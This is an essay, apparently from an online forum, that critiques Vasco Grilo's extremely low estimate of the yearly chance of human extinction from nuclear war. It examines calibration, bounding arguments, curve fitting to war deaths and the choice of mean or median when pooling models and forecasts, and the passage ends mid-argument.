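Thomas Kwa gave Grilo two examples of models whose tiny probabilities were misleading. One was the *Gaussian copula*, which was used to assess mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis. This formula combines each borrower's chance of default with assumptions about how closely defaults move together. Kwa wrote that in 2007 this method would have given a default probability of something like 10⁻²⁰⁰, yet the securities defaulted.

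Historical errors have been less extreme. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated collateralised debt obligations, many of which pooled pieces of mortgage securities, a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, so the agency's figure was too low by a factor of more than 200. That is a terrible error, but far smaller than 200 orders of magnitude.

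A number like 10⁻²⁰⁰ comes from ignoring the links between borrowers. If 154 borrowers each have a 5% chance of default and they default independently, the chance that all of them default is about 10⁻²⁰⁰. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.3, it is about 10⁻¹⁰. Kwa's number therefore poorly describes what the copula did, but the example still illustrates a model failure. The people who rated the securities underestimated how many borrowers would default together when house prices fell across the country.

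Kwa's other example is a program that should print random digits but starts with 200 zeros. If the program works properly, the probability of this is exactly 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if 1 in 1,000 such programs has a bug, and 1 in 100 of those bugs makes the program print only zeros, the probability is about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the bug. Grilo had remarked that his own figure from past wars was still about 1% of his final estimate. Kwa answered that raising the program's first estimate by the same factor of 100, from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹⁸, would hardly help.

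Programmers know that bugs can produce strings of zeros, and lenders knew that house prices could fall. Both events are easy to imagine if the model is wrong. Grilo himself had offered a similar example, a model that gave a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fall in world output from 2008 to 2009. He agreed that most of the real risk would have come from the model being wrong. But world output fell by only 0.743%, and past economic trends would have shown that recessions are plausible. He thought human extinction was a far more extreme event, and that the record of past wars made it look astronomically unlikely.

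Grilo also compared his estimate to the chance of a human growing ten metres tall, which is astronomically low even though the human body is very complex. A mistake in the statistics of height would not make such a person much more likely, because bones and hearts could not cope with that size. Kwa replied that researchers have measured billions of people but have never observed a nuclear war of the relevant kind. He thought Grilo was more like someone trying to predict the height of an adult human after studying a few thousand monkeys and one human infant (the Second World War), while new species (technological progress) kept appearing.

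Grilo answered that he had not relied on a single model, since his analysis of past wars used 111 models. Using many models protects against a bad choice of curve, but all 111 depend on the same record, so it doesn't help if past wars are a poor guide to nuclear ones.

His other defence was that the superforecasters could be right only if 99.9998% of the risk lay outside his model and was also missing from the tournament's report, whose arguments he had taken into account. But an argument that is very likely to be sound can still miss nearly all of the risk, as the engineer's sound-dam model does.

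### Grilo's allowance for the unknown

Grilo's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction after a failure of food production already includes an allowance for unknown dangers. He agreed that a figure such as 10⁻²⁰, which leaves out that allowance, would be far too confident.

But Grilo based the number on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which averages over good years and bad ones. Suppose a typical mammal species suffers a collapse of its food supply across its whole range once every 10,000 years, and dies out only during such collapses. To last a million years on average, it must have a 1 in 100 chance of dying out in each collapse. With that figure, his model of nuclear war would give a risk of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, above the superforecasters' estimate.

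Food production figures give some support to Grilo's reply that a food shortage would only bring humans down to an ordinary mammal's level of risk. In 2010 the world produced about 3,500 kilocalories per person per day, while his threshold for a failure of food production was 1,910. Production could therefore fall a long way before humanity was anywhere near the position of an animal that is always short of food.

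There are other reasons to think humans would cope better than a typical mammal. *Extinction of the human species* observes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a wide range of environments and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves. Grilo cited a study of nuclear winter in which 150 million tonnes of soot reduce food production to 1,080 kilocalories per person per day. That is less than a resting body needs, so everybody would starve if people shared the food equally. But they probably wouldn't share it equally, and in the second year Australia's output of major crops and fish would be 24% above normal.

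These are good reasons to reject 1 in 100, but they don't show that the right number is 1 in a million rather than, say, 1 in 10,000. We can't use the mammal record to choose between those two, because it doesn't separate famine years from other years. Grilo's number is a judgement about how humans would fare in a famine, and he would need to defend it as one.

The allowance also covers only what happens after food production fails. Carl Shulman, who thought Ord's estimate too high, raised a danger that need not involve food. In an all-out war, a state might release a large hidden arsenal of biological weapons, including some designed to cause pandemics. Grilo asked whether there was any evidence for this. The scenario is speculative, but even a small chance of it would matter. If one nuclear war in a million led to extinction this way, the yearly risk would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, about 24 times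 the result of Grilo's nuclear model.

Finally, Grilo removes most of the one-in-a-million allowance when he takes the geometric mean of his nuclear model and the record of past wars. His final estimate is 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year. Dividing it by his own probability that a nuclear war happens and food production fails gives a chance of extinction after such a failure of only about 1 in 93 million. He argues that the war record already includes indirect effects because it counts soldiers who died of disease and hunger, but those soldiers died in wars that left most of the world's farmland untouched. Anyone who accepts the one-in-a-million allowance and the earlier steps of the nuclear model should instead use that model's result of 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

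## How small a probability can evidence support?

Thomas Kwa asked Grilo whether he could make 170 billion predictions about independent topics and expect to be wrong only once. A probability of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² implies that error rate if Grilo is *well calibrated*, meaning that events he gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Grilo didn't claim he could pass this test. He said he had no calibrated intuitions about rare events, and that someone might easily guess that a lottery ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning when the true chance is 10⁻⁸. Intuition is a poor guide at this scale, so a number like his needs other support.

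Kwa also asked, more narrowly, whether Grilo was 99.9999% sure that he had not overlooked a set of conditions under which civilisation would quickly collapse, and which a nuclear war had at least a 0.001% chance of causing. Grilo correctly answered that two of the nines should be dropped, because the yearly chance of a nuclear war is only about 1%. If such a collapse meant extinction, his estimate would allow at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance that the conditions exist, so he would have to be about 99.995% sure that they don't.

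That sounds much easier than making 170 billion predictions. A tiny probability is often the product of several larger ones, which people can examine one at a time. But the answer depends heavily on what the overlooked conditions would do. If a nuclear war had a 1% chance of causing them, rather than 0.001%, Grilo could allow only a 1 in 22 million chance that they exist.

### A million statements

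Kwa's test goes back at least to *Infinite Certainty* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. Yudkowsky argued that being 99.99% sure of something means claiming you could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thought people might manage this for 2 + 2 = 4, but not for "53 is a prime number" if each statement needed a new way of checking it. At one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, making a million would take about a year, and making Grilo's 170 billion would take about 160,000 years.

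Yudkowsky referred to a story that Peter de Blanc (2008) took from an online chat and told in a post also called *Infinite Certainty*. Somebody bet that they could tell in their head whether numbers were prime, and kept going until they made a mistake and lost. Anyone can confirm that 53 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a person with a calculator could get through hundreds of such numbers without an error. How sure someone can be depends on their method as well as on the subject.

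Experiments show that people are far too confident when they rely on memory and judgement. Scott Alexander summarised some that used true-or-false trivia questions. People who said they were 99% sure of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time.

Even a perfect record of predictions is weak evidence that a probability is very small. If someone makes *n* independent predictions and gets them all right, statisticians can usually rule out only error rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A thousand correct predictions are compatible with an error rate of 0.3%. Grilo would need about 500 billion predictions without a mistake to support his figure this way.

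Yet people can be very sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Suppose 100 million people hold one ticket each and exactly one ticket wins. Someone who refused to give any event a probability below one in a million would have to expect at least 100 winners. If the jackpot were $10 million, they would also value each ticket at $10 or more, when it is worth 10 cents. Alexander pointed out that he could easily make a million predictions of this kind by going through a list of ticket holders and writing that each one will lose.

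The buyer might be wrong about the rules or the number of tickets. But errors like these give no reason to favour one ticket over another, and since only one can win, the average ticket can't have more than its share of the probability. So the buyer can justify a figure of 10⁻⁸ even if they are far less than 99.999999% sure they have understood the lottery. Nobody has a comparable way of dividing up the possible outcomes of a nuclear war, so if Grilo's argument is wrong, nothing like this keeps the chance of extinction low.

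### Does doubt need a reason?

In *Advancing Certainty* (2010), a user of the discussion site LessWrong called komponisto argued that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. Komponisto thought the image of making a million statements was misleading because it brings to mind a tired person who is bound to slip up, whereas a probability measures the strength of the evidence, not stamina. Komponisto suggested imagining a computer that holds all your beliefs about the world, works through thousands of cases in seconds and prints a probability for each, and then asking how many of those would be wrong.

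Yudkowsky said that he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto answered that a belief in one's own fallibility needs evidence like any other belief: "If you're uncertain, there has to be a reason you're uncertain." By this reasoning, people who cite Lord Kelvin's mistakes should find out why he went wrong and avoid doing the same, and his failures are then weaker evidence against a modern calculation.

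Ord and colleagues' formula implies that a chance of error in an argument raises the estimate only if the event is more likely when the argument is flawed. A mistake in working out lottery odds, for example, doesn't make the ticket win. So someone who makes a mistake in one calculation out of 100,000 can still be justified in giving some events a probability below 1 in 100,000, although a commenter objected that they shouldn't.

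Komponisto gave the example of a marble statue that waves its hand because its atoms all happen to move the same way at once. Physicists can calculate a fantastically low probability for this, and it would be absurd to raise it to 1% because people do badly in trivia experiments. Another commenter replied that anyone who actually saw a statue wave would suspect an elaborate prank, which perhaps has a one in a million chance of happening. The physicists' number covers only one way the statue might seem to wave. Similarly, a calculation of how likely humanity is to starve after a nuclear war can't by itself show the total probability that the war would cause extinction.

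*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) distinguishes the probability inside an argument, which is the result of its calculation, from the probability outside it, which must also allow for the argument being wrong. Alexander discussed somebody who had used a calculation to give evolution an absurdly low probability. Even a person who had made one statement about an equally hard question in every Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) since the Big Bang, and had never been wrong, could justify a probability no lower than about 1 in 10⁶¹.

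Alexander disagreed with much of komponisto's post. He thought that physicists who have learned from Kelvin's mistakes belong in the same category as earlier scientists who had learned from their predecessors' mistakes, and some of those earlier scientists were still wrong. Komponisto replied that people on LessWrong often objected to low numbers out of a general worry about overconfidence, without finding a flaw in the reasoning.

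They also disagreed about the murder case against Amanda Knox, an American student. An Italian court had convicted her, but komponisto put the probability that she was guilty at 1 in 1,000. (Italy's highest court cleared her of the murder in 2015.) Alexander doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. A third user suggested that the relevant skill was recognising which trials are clear-cut. Someone with that skill could get many difficult cases wrong and still be right about nearly all the cases they call obvious.

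For Grilo, the question is then whether human extinction through war is a clear-cut case. Other people's failed forecasts give him some reason for caution, but a critic would do better to describe a specific route to extinction that he has underrated. Alexander later used this method, without relying on a general rule about modesty, against people who gave human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century. He suggested that evolution might have got from a rat's brain to a human one mostly by making it bigger. If there was a 10% chance of that, and a 10% chance that researchers could match a rat's brain this century, this route alone gave human-level AI a 1 in 100 chance.

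### Four billion species

Linch Zhang doubted a prior far below one in a billion. He wrote that perhaps four billion species have existed, so even being nearly certain that none of them ever died out through conflict couldn't justify a prior much below 1 in 4 billion.

The argument resembles a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next one. For the old dam, which has stood for 200 years, it gives 1 in 202 a year. The engineer's figure was about 1 in 69,000 because she also used her knowledge of dams. Laplace's rule is useful when people know almost nothing except the number of trials, but its estimates can be far too high when they know more.

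Zhang noticed another problem with his figure. He had counted species, but Grilo's estimate is for a single year. If species last about a million years on average, four billion of them add up to 4 × 10¹⁵ years of existence. If none went extinct through conflict in all that time, the record would support a prior of around 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁶ a year, far below Grilo's estimate.

Zhang considered this a much worse prior, in part because he strongly suspected that some species had died out through conflict. He thought this was a plausible fate for other human species. If there were ten human species, each lasted a million years, and one died out through conflict, the rate would be 1 in 10 million a year, hundreds of millions of times the rate for all species together.

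The result therefore depends almost entirely on which species are similar enough to count. Most of the four billion couldn't wage war, and none of the others had nuclear weapons. The species count is compatible with Grilo's estimate but doesn't support it.

### As tall as the distance to the Sun

Grilo answered Zhang with curves fitted to the record of war deaths and with an analogy. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, the chance that a person born in 2024 would grow taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun couldn't be much lower than one in a million, because our species has existed for only about a million years. The real chance is obviously far lower. Grilo said this is shown by human heights, which roughly follow a *normal distribution*, a bell curve on which extreme values are very rare.

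Zhang agreed that nobody will grow that tall, but said that he wasn't relying on the bell curve. He gave several physical reasons:

- If a body doubles in every dimension, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its bones and muscles only fourfold, so a giant would collapse.
- There probably isn't enough food on Earth to build such a body.
- People can't breathe outside the atmosphere.
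- A child who grew two feet a year for 120 years would reach only about 70 metres. (To reach the Sun in that time, they would have to grow about 40 metres every second.)

These are *bounding arguments*, which identify something the event would require and show that this requirement is impossible or extremely hard to meet. *Curve fitting* instead extends the pattern of past cases to cases larger than any on record. A bounding argument can work without any past cases, provided that people understand the mechanism.

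Several bounding arguments together can support an extremely small probability. If four arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 10⁻¹². But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single misunderstanding undermines all four, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a million. It is hard to think of a misunderstanding that would undermine all the arguments against the existence of a person as tall as the distance to the Sun, because food, breathing and the strength of bone have so little to do with one another.

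Zhang then chose a height that physics doesn't exclude. He assumed that men average 172 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm. On a normal curve, the tallest of the roughly 70 million boys born in a year should reach about 218 cm, and it's extremely unlikely that any would reach 242 cm. But Zhang wasn't confident that none would. He offered to bet on a boy reaching that height if somebody gave him odds of a million to one.

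He was right to distrust the curve. With his figures, it gives a boy a chance of about 10⁻¹⁸ of reaching 242 cm, so the expected number among the roughly 3 billion boys born since 1980 is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Yet, as another forum member noted, several people born since 1980 have grown taller than that. The curve describes most men well, but it underestimates the chance of reaching this height by a factor of more than 500 million. One reason is that unusual medical conditions, such as tumours that cause excess growth hormone, can make a few people far taller than the ordinary causes of height would. A nuclear war might likewise differ from earlier wars in how it kills people.

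Grilo turned down the bet. He explained that he had used only the most extreme years in the war record, whereas Zhang's example extended a curve from the middle of the distribution. The 33rd tallest person on record was 2.42 metres tall, so the same method wouldn't have made that height look astronomically unlikely. This is a good defence against the charge that he fitted the wrong part of the data, but Zhang's main concern was that there were too few data to rule out a badly wrong model.

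Zhang wrote that with fewer than a thousand observations, it isn't hard to find distributions that fit the data but give much larger events a small yet significant probability. Even good theoretical reasons for a particular shape would make him only about 100 times as confident in it. If there is a 1% chance that Grilo's curve has the wrong shape, Grilo's final figure holds only if the alternatives predict less than 5.93 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year on average.

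Grilo agreed that it was unclear whether the war record implied a yearly risk above or below 10⁻⁹. He relied instead on his separate model of nuclear war, which doesn't use those curves and gives 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. He also asked Zhang for his own estimate and for concrete scenarios that would make the risk as high as Ord thought. Zhang said he had not come up with a model or a bound he was happy with. Zhang's objections give good reason to doubt Grilo's precision, but they don't show how high the risk is.

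### Can anyone bound the risk from nuclear war?

Kwa suggested that someone might get an upper limit by considering a huge number of ways humanity could die out and excluding them one by one, but he didn't see how this could lead to anything near 10⁻¹².

Some evidence for such an argument exists. The food that Australia could still produce in a nuclear winter is an obstacle to extinction by famine, but a smaller obstacle to extinction by a man-made pandemic. The analyst would need a separate argument for the pandemic and for every other route on the list.

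The list might also be incomplete. Suppose the analyst excludes every route on it and is 99.9% sure that it is complete. Suppose also that, if a route is missing, a nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. With Grilo's 1.31% yearly chance of nuclear war, the possibility of a missing route adds about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ to the yearly risk, more than 2,000 times his estimate. To bring this down to his estimate, the analyst would have to be about 99.99995% sure that the list was complete. Biologists don't face this difficulty with the giant, because a person that tall would need food and strong enough bones however they came to grow.

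### What forecasters' numbers can show

Another way to judge a very small probability is to ask people with a good forecasting record. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed the individual answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In his table, superforecasters made eight of the ten forecasts that put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at exactly zero, although he had counted six in his reply to Clare.

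A prior of zero differs from even a very small one because no evidence can raise it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero. If the engineer had given the cracked-dam model no weight at all, she would have had to keep ignoring it even after seeing water pour through the wall. Grilo called the zeros unreasonable and left them out of his averages.

Three other forecasters gave positive answers equivalent to 1.28 × 10⁻¹³ a year or less, also well below Grilo's own estimate. But such low answers were unusual. Excluding the zeros, the median was 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and 90% of the answers lay between about 9 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, a nearly 6,000-fold range.

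It is hard to tell which of these people are right, even from their records on other questions. Many forecasting contests use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance loses 0.000001 points, and someone who gave it one in a trillion loses practically nothing. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score and still be wrong by many orders of magnitude about rare events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk wait a long time to learn how accurate they were, and that good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

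The form of a question can change people's estimates by orders of magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also surveyed the general public. When it asked for odds of the form "1 in X" instead of percentages, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. This 750,000-fold difference is almost as large as the gap between Grilo's estimate and the figure he derived from Ord's book.

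One forum member suspected that percentages lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, and asked whether superforecasters and experts do the same. If they do, their answers might be far too high. But asking for odds could also push answers too low, especially if the question comes with examples of very rare events. Another member proposed a test to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning, and others would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

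An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's research plans. A forum member suggested asking for comparisons with other unlikely events, and giving more weight to forecasters who had shown they could handle small probabilities. Comparisons might help people who can't picture the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, but the choice of events would give the researcher a new way to influence the answer.

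Breaking the forecast into steps is more informative. The tournament asked separately about a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The group medians for the period to 2100 were as follows.

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Extinction from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Experts on the subject | 8% | 0.55% |

Dividing one median by the other suggests that superforecasters gave such a catastrophe about a 1 in 54 chance of ending in extinction and experts gave it about 1 in 15, though this is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement, which might explain some of the difference between the groups. But both groups' estimates are far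 higher than the one in a million that Grilo gave for extinction after a failure of food production.

The first two steps of Grilo's nuclear model, a war and a failure of food production, together have a yearly probability of about 1 in 1,800. His result is astronomically small because of the probability he gives the last step. If a food failure is roughly the kind of catastrophe the superforecasters had in mind, their estimate for that last step differs from his by a factor of about 18,000. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that step.

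## Should the estimate follow the mean or the median of the models?

Grilo's final estimate combines a model of nuclear war with a figure he drew from past wars, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. That figure is the median result of 100 curves he fitted to a single record of war deaths. The arithmetic mean of those results is 0.132% a year, about 21 billion times as high. This factor is far larger than the one separating Grilo's final estimate from the figure he derived from Ord's book.

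### Fitting curves to war deaths

For *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo used the Correlates of War dataset, which counts the soldiers who died of fighting, disease or hunger in each year from 1816 to 2014. He expressed the deaths as a share of the world population. He then kept only the deadliest tenth of the years, about 20, to estimate how likely even deadlier years were.

A computer program adjusted 111 types of probability distribution to match those years as closely as possible. Each fitted curve gives the chance that a very deadly year reaches any chosen toll, including tolls far beyond the record. Grilo multiplied this chance by 10%, because only a tenth of years belong to the deadliest group. He assumed wars kill as many civilians as soldiers, so humanity would die out in a year when soldiers' deaths equalled half the world population. That is about 330 times the share who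 died in the worst year on record.

The median depends heavily on the assumed share of civilians among the dead. If soldiers account for only 10% of the dead, the median rises to 9.02 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 14,000 times as high. Grilo treated this as a pessimistic case, but he later calculated that soldiers made up only about 14% of the dead in the Congo wars of 1996 to 2003.

Nearly all the curves matched the data well, and 102 of them had an R² (the share of the data's variation that a curve reproduces) of at least 99.7%. But the program compared each curve with a bar chart of the data, and Grilo set the number of bars to the square root of the number of data points, so twenty points give four or five bars. Many of the curves have three or more adjustable parameters, so a near-perfect match to so few bars is weak evidence that a curve is right.

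The curves give very different probabilities for events deadlier than any in the data. Under the *Pareto distribution*, or power law, each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by the same factor, and the yearly extinction risk is 0.0122%. The *generalised Pareto* has an extra parameter that can bend the curve down to zero at some maximum number of deaths. In Grilo's best fit of this type, that maximum is below extinction, so the risk is exactly 0.

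Grilo wrote that the results of the 102 well-fitting curves ranged from 0 to 15.7% a year. The upper figure must be a mistake, because he multiplied every result by 10%, so none can exceed 10%. In a later comment he gave 2.95% as the highest of all 111 results.

The lowest results are hard to believe too. Among the ten curves that fit best, the median probability of a year in which war kills even 1% of humanity is zero. A toll of 1% is little more than three times the worst yearly toll in the record, once civilians are included, and an all-out nuclear war could plausibly exceed it. In the same study, Grilo cites his own estimate of 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ for the chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war would kill half of humanity before 2050, which is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The median of his 100 curves gives a lower probability, 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, for a year in which war kills only a tenth of humanity.

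### Why Clare's figure was so much higher

Clare's estimate of about 1% for this century comes from *How likely is World War III?* (2022). He relied on a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller had fitted to the sizes of past wars. Clare gave 35% credence to the risk of war being unchanged since the Second World War. In that case he expected a war every two years, each with a 0.06% chance of causing extinction. He gave the other 65% to a "durable peace", in which he expected a war every five years, each with a 0.03% chance of causing extinction.

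The yearly risk is then 0.03% under the first hypothesis and 0.006% under the second. Weighting them and adding up the years to 2100 gives about 1.1%. Grilo worked from 0.95%, which he converted to 0.0124% a year.

Grilo called it remarkable that this figure agrees with the 0.0122% from his own Pareto curve. A match to within 2% must be partly luck, since Clare's result depends on how he divided his credence between the two hypotheses. But the match suggests that they disagree mainly because Clare used one shape of curve and Grilo used 111.

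After reading the study, Clare accepted that his estimate was too high and that he should have allowed for other curves, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. He still gave the power law some credence because it has at least some theoretical support, and he hadn't seen similar arguments for the other curves.

Grilo answered that a power law must fail at some point. A power law implies that a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, and 80 billion deaths are impossible. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend, but the size of the population only requires it to bend at the point where everyone is dead. Whether it bends much earlier depends on how wars work.

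He also appealed to a theorem from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, that the far tails of most common distributions resemble a generalised Pareto distribution. He acknowledged in a note that the theorem applies to deaths, whereas he had fitted his curves to the logarithms of deaths, which need not follow the same shape.

### Clauset's objections

Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for many years, pointed out in comments on a draft that a high R² does not show that a curve fits heavy-tailed data well, and that other methods are more reliable. He also warned against judging the tail by its appearance, because there are so few very large wars that the end of the tail often seems to bend downwards even when the data come from a power law.

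Grilo accepted that the end of the tail is noisy. He argued that this was a reason to rely more on prior knowledge, and that prior knowledge favours a thinner tail because deaths can't exceed the population.

Clauset noted that the result from extreme value theory holds only as the number of wars approaches infinity, and that nobody can tell how close the existing record comes to that limit. He also questioned the assumption that wars are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same over long periods. Grilo replied that this would matter for an estimate of how long humanity will last, but not for near-term risk.

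Clare thought it did matter for the near future. He argued that the Second World War was so large partly because globalisation and new weapons had shifted the range of possible outcomes, and that this range has probably shifted again since. Grilo responded that better weapons often bring better defences, and that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries.

Clare also objected to counting years instead of wars, since a major war lasts several years. Grilo counted years because births replace many of the dead, so a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not end humanity. That is a good reason to define extinction by yearly deaths, but it doesn't make the years independent. The two world wars account for 12 of the roughly 20 years in his sample.

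Clauset said of the existing numbers that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". To do the analysis properly, he advised, Grilo should first find out which curves are statistically plausible, then treat them as a group, allow for uncertainty about each curve's parameters, and derive a probability distribution for the event.

Clauset's own 2018 power-law extrapolation gave a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years, or about 0.05% a year. For Grilo's estimate of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ to be right as well, such a war would have only about a 1 in 8 billion chance of causing extinction.

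Ryan Greenblatt, a forum member, proposed testing the method on asteroids. He suspected that if Grilo fitted curves to the last 200 years of asteroid deaths, he would get an absurdly low probability of an impact that kills over a billion people. Grilo answered that this would be much less reliable than extrapolating from war deaths, since asteroid deaths in that period were at least seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, compared with 2.5 for war deaths. He added that a study had put the extinction risk from asteroids and comets at 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. This doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because a much smaller and more common asteroid could kill the billion people he had asked about.

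### One curve in 111

If Grilo gave all 111 curves equal weight, the Pareto curve alone would add 0.0122% ÷ 111, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, to the overall probability. This is 17 million times his median, and the other curves can't reduce it. For the overall probability to be as low as his median of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, the Pareto curve's weight could be at most 1 in 1.9 billion.

Under *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo reported how the averages change as he includes more curves, starting with those that fit best:

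| Curves included | Median yearly risk of extinction | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| best 10 | 0 | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| best 33 | 0 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| best 34 | 0 | 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| best 100 | 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.132% |

(He also said that none of the first 33 results exceeds 9.07 × 10⁻¹⁴. One of the two figures must be wrong, because a mean can't exceed the largest value.)

The jump in the third row comes from a single curve with a yearly risk of 0.0219%. Grilo had a strong intuition that one curve should not raise an estimate by eight orders of magnitude when 33 others give a risk of practically zero. He thought it should get far less weight, perhaps roughly none.

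Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion. If ten models of a tail each have a prior of 10%, and there are too few data on the tail to favour one over another, each model keeps roughly its 10% and the overall probability is close to the arithmetic mean. He thought outliers should dominate this mean because they account for most of the risk in a tail. Jaime Sevilla, whom Grilo asked for his view, also thought the arithmetic mean more appropriate here, because the possibility of a fat tail dominates the uncertainty and the priority is to rule it out.

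Grilo conceded that Greenblatt was right "in theory", since war deaths can't follow two different distributions at once. He also agreed that the curves might deserve equal priors and that their fit to the data hardly changes their weights. But he thought predictions further from the median should get less weight, and that using the median was a simple way to do this.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If the curves start with equal weights and the data barely change those weights, the overall probability is close to the arithmetic mean. To reach a lower number, Grilo needs evidence against the high-risk curves beyond their fit to 20 years of data, and he would have to reject many of them. One of the milder curves he mentioned gives a yearly risk of 3.41 × 10⁻⁷. At a weight of 1 in 111, that curve alone contributes about 48,000 times his median to the overall probability.

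The plain mean of 0.132% isn't a credible overall probability either. It gives every curve the same weight just for being in a software library. Some of the types are also special cases of others, as the exponential and the Pareto are of the generalised Pareto. A handful of the 100 results, none above 2.95%, make up much of the total.

Clare had suggested the geometric mean as a compromise, but Grilo found that it was always zero, because the best-fitting curve gives a risk of zero and a single zero makes the whole product zero. He later excluded zeros when he averaged the tournament's forecasts, but he kept them in the war study, where they hold the median at zero until he includes at least 84 curves.

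### Averaging forecasts

Grilo's case for the median draws on the practice of combining forecasts, where the arithmetic mean has a weakness. He quoted an example from Sevilla in which an outsider who knows little about an event gives it a 10% chance, while an insider with privileged information gives it 1 in 1,000. *Arithmetic pooling*, the ordinary average of the two probabilities, gives 5.05%. If the insider had been more confident and said 1 in 10,000, the average would be 5.005%, so the insider's extra evidence makes almost no difference.

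*Geometric pooling* averages the odds by multiplying them and taking a root. The outsider's odds are 1 to 9 and the insider's are 1 to 999, so the square root of their product is about 1 to 95, a probability of 1.04%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000, the result falls to 0.33%. Geometric pooling therefore gives much more influence to somebody who has good reason to be very sure.

Grilo made a similar point with seven forecasts, each a tenth of the one before, from 10% to 1 in 10 million. Their arithmetic mean is 1.59%, which is 159 times the median of 0.01%. He also pooled them using the geometric mean of their odds and got 0.0152%, but he had treated the odds for 1% as 1 to 81 instead of 1 to 99 and made the same kind of mistake for the lower forecasts. The correct figure is 0.0102%, almost the same as the median.

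He objected that using the arithmetic mean amounts to ignoring the four or five lowest forecasts. This still holds in the sense he intended after the odds are corrected, because the arithmetic mean lies between the geometric pool of the three highest forecasts (1.03%) and that of the two highest (3.24%).

The six lower forecasts reduce the arithmetic mean from 10% to 1.59%, so it is a little unfair to say that the mean ignores them. Whether a low forecaster says 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million hardly affects the mean, but somebody who gives that forecaster a seventh of the weight has little reason to care, because either forecast adds almost nothing to the probability of the event.

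Grilo also cited resolved Metaculus questions, on which the median of the forecasts had beaten their arithmetic mean. The margin was small, though. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the median had a Brier score of 0.121 over about 850 questions and the mean had 0.122 (lower is better). Errors about very rare events also barely worsen a Brier score, so the result is weak evidence about which average to use for extinction.

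His other example was Samotsvety, a group of accomplished forecasters. Seven members had estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London during a particular October, and their answers ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the rest, which gives about 0.066%. The arithmetic mean of all seven would have been 0.2%, only three times as high. Accepting a threefold difference for the sake of robustness doesn't show that the group would accept a 21-billion-fold one. Greenblatt said both the method and the spread of the answers scared him.

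*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes two approaches to choosing a pooling method. In the empirical approach, researchers test different methods on past forecasts with known outcomes and pick the one that performs best. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so the choice has to rest on theory, in particular on why the estimates differ.

### Are curves like forecasters?

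Forecasters often disagree because they know different things. Suppose two inspectors each start with even odds that the old dam has a crack, and each runs an independent test. Both get a result that is nine times as likely if the dam is sound as if it is cracked, so each reports a 10% chance of a crack. The arithmetic mean, the geometric pool and the median are all 10%. But somebody who has both test results should multiply the even starting odds by one ninth twice, which gives odds of 1 to 81, or a 1.2% chance.

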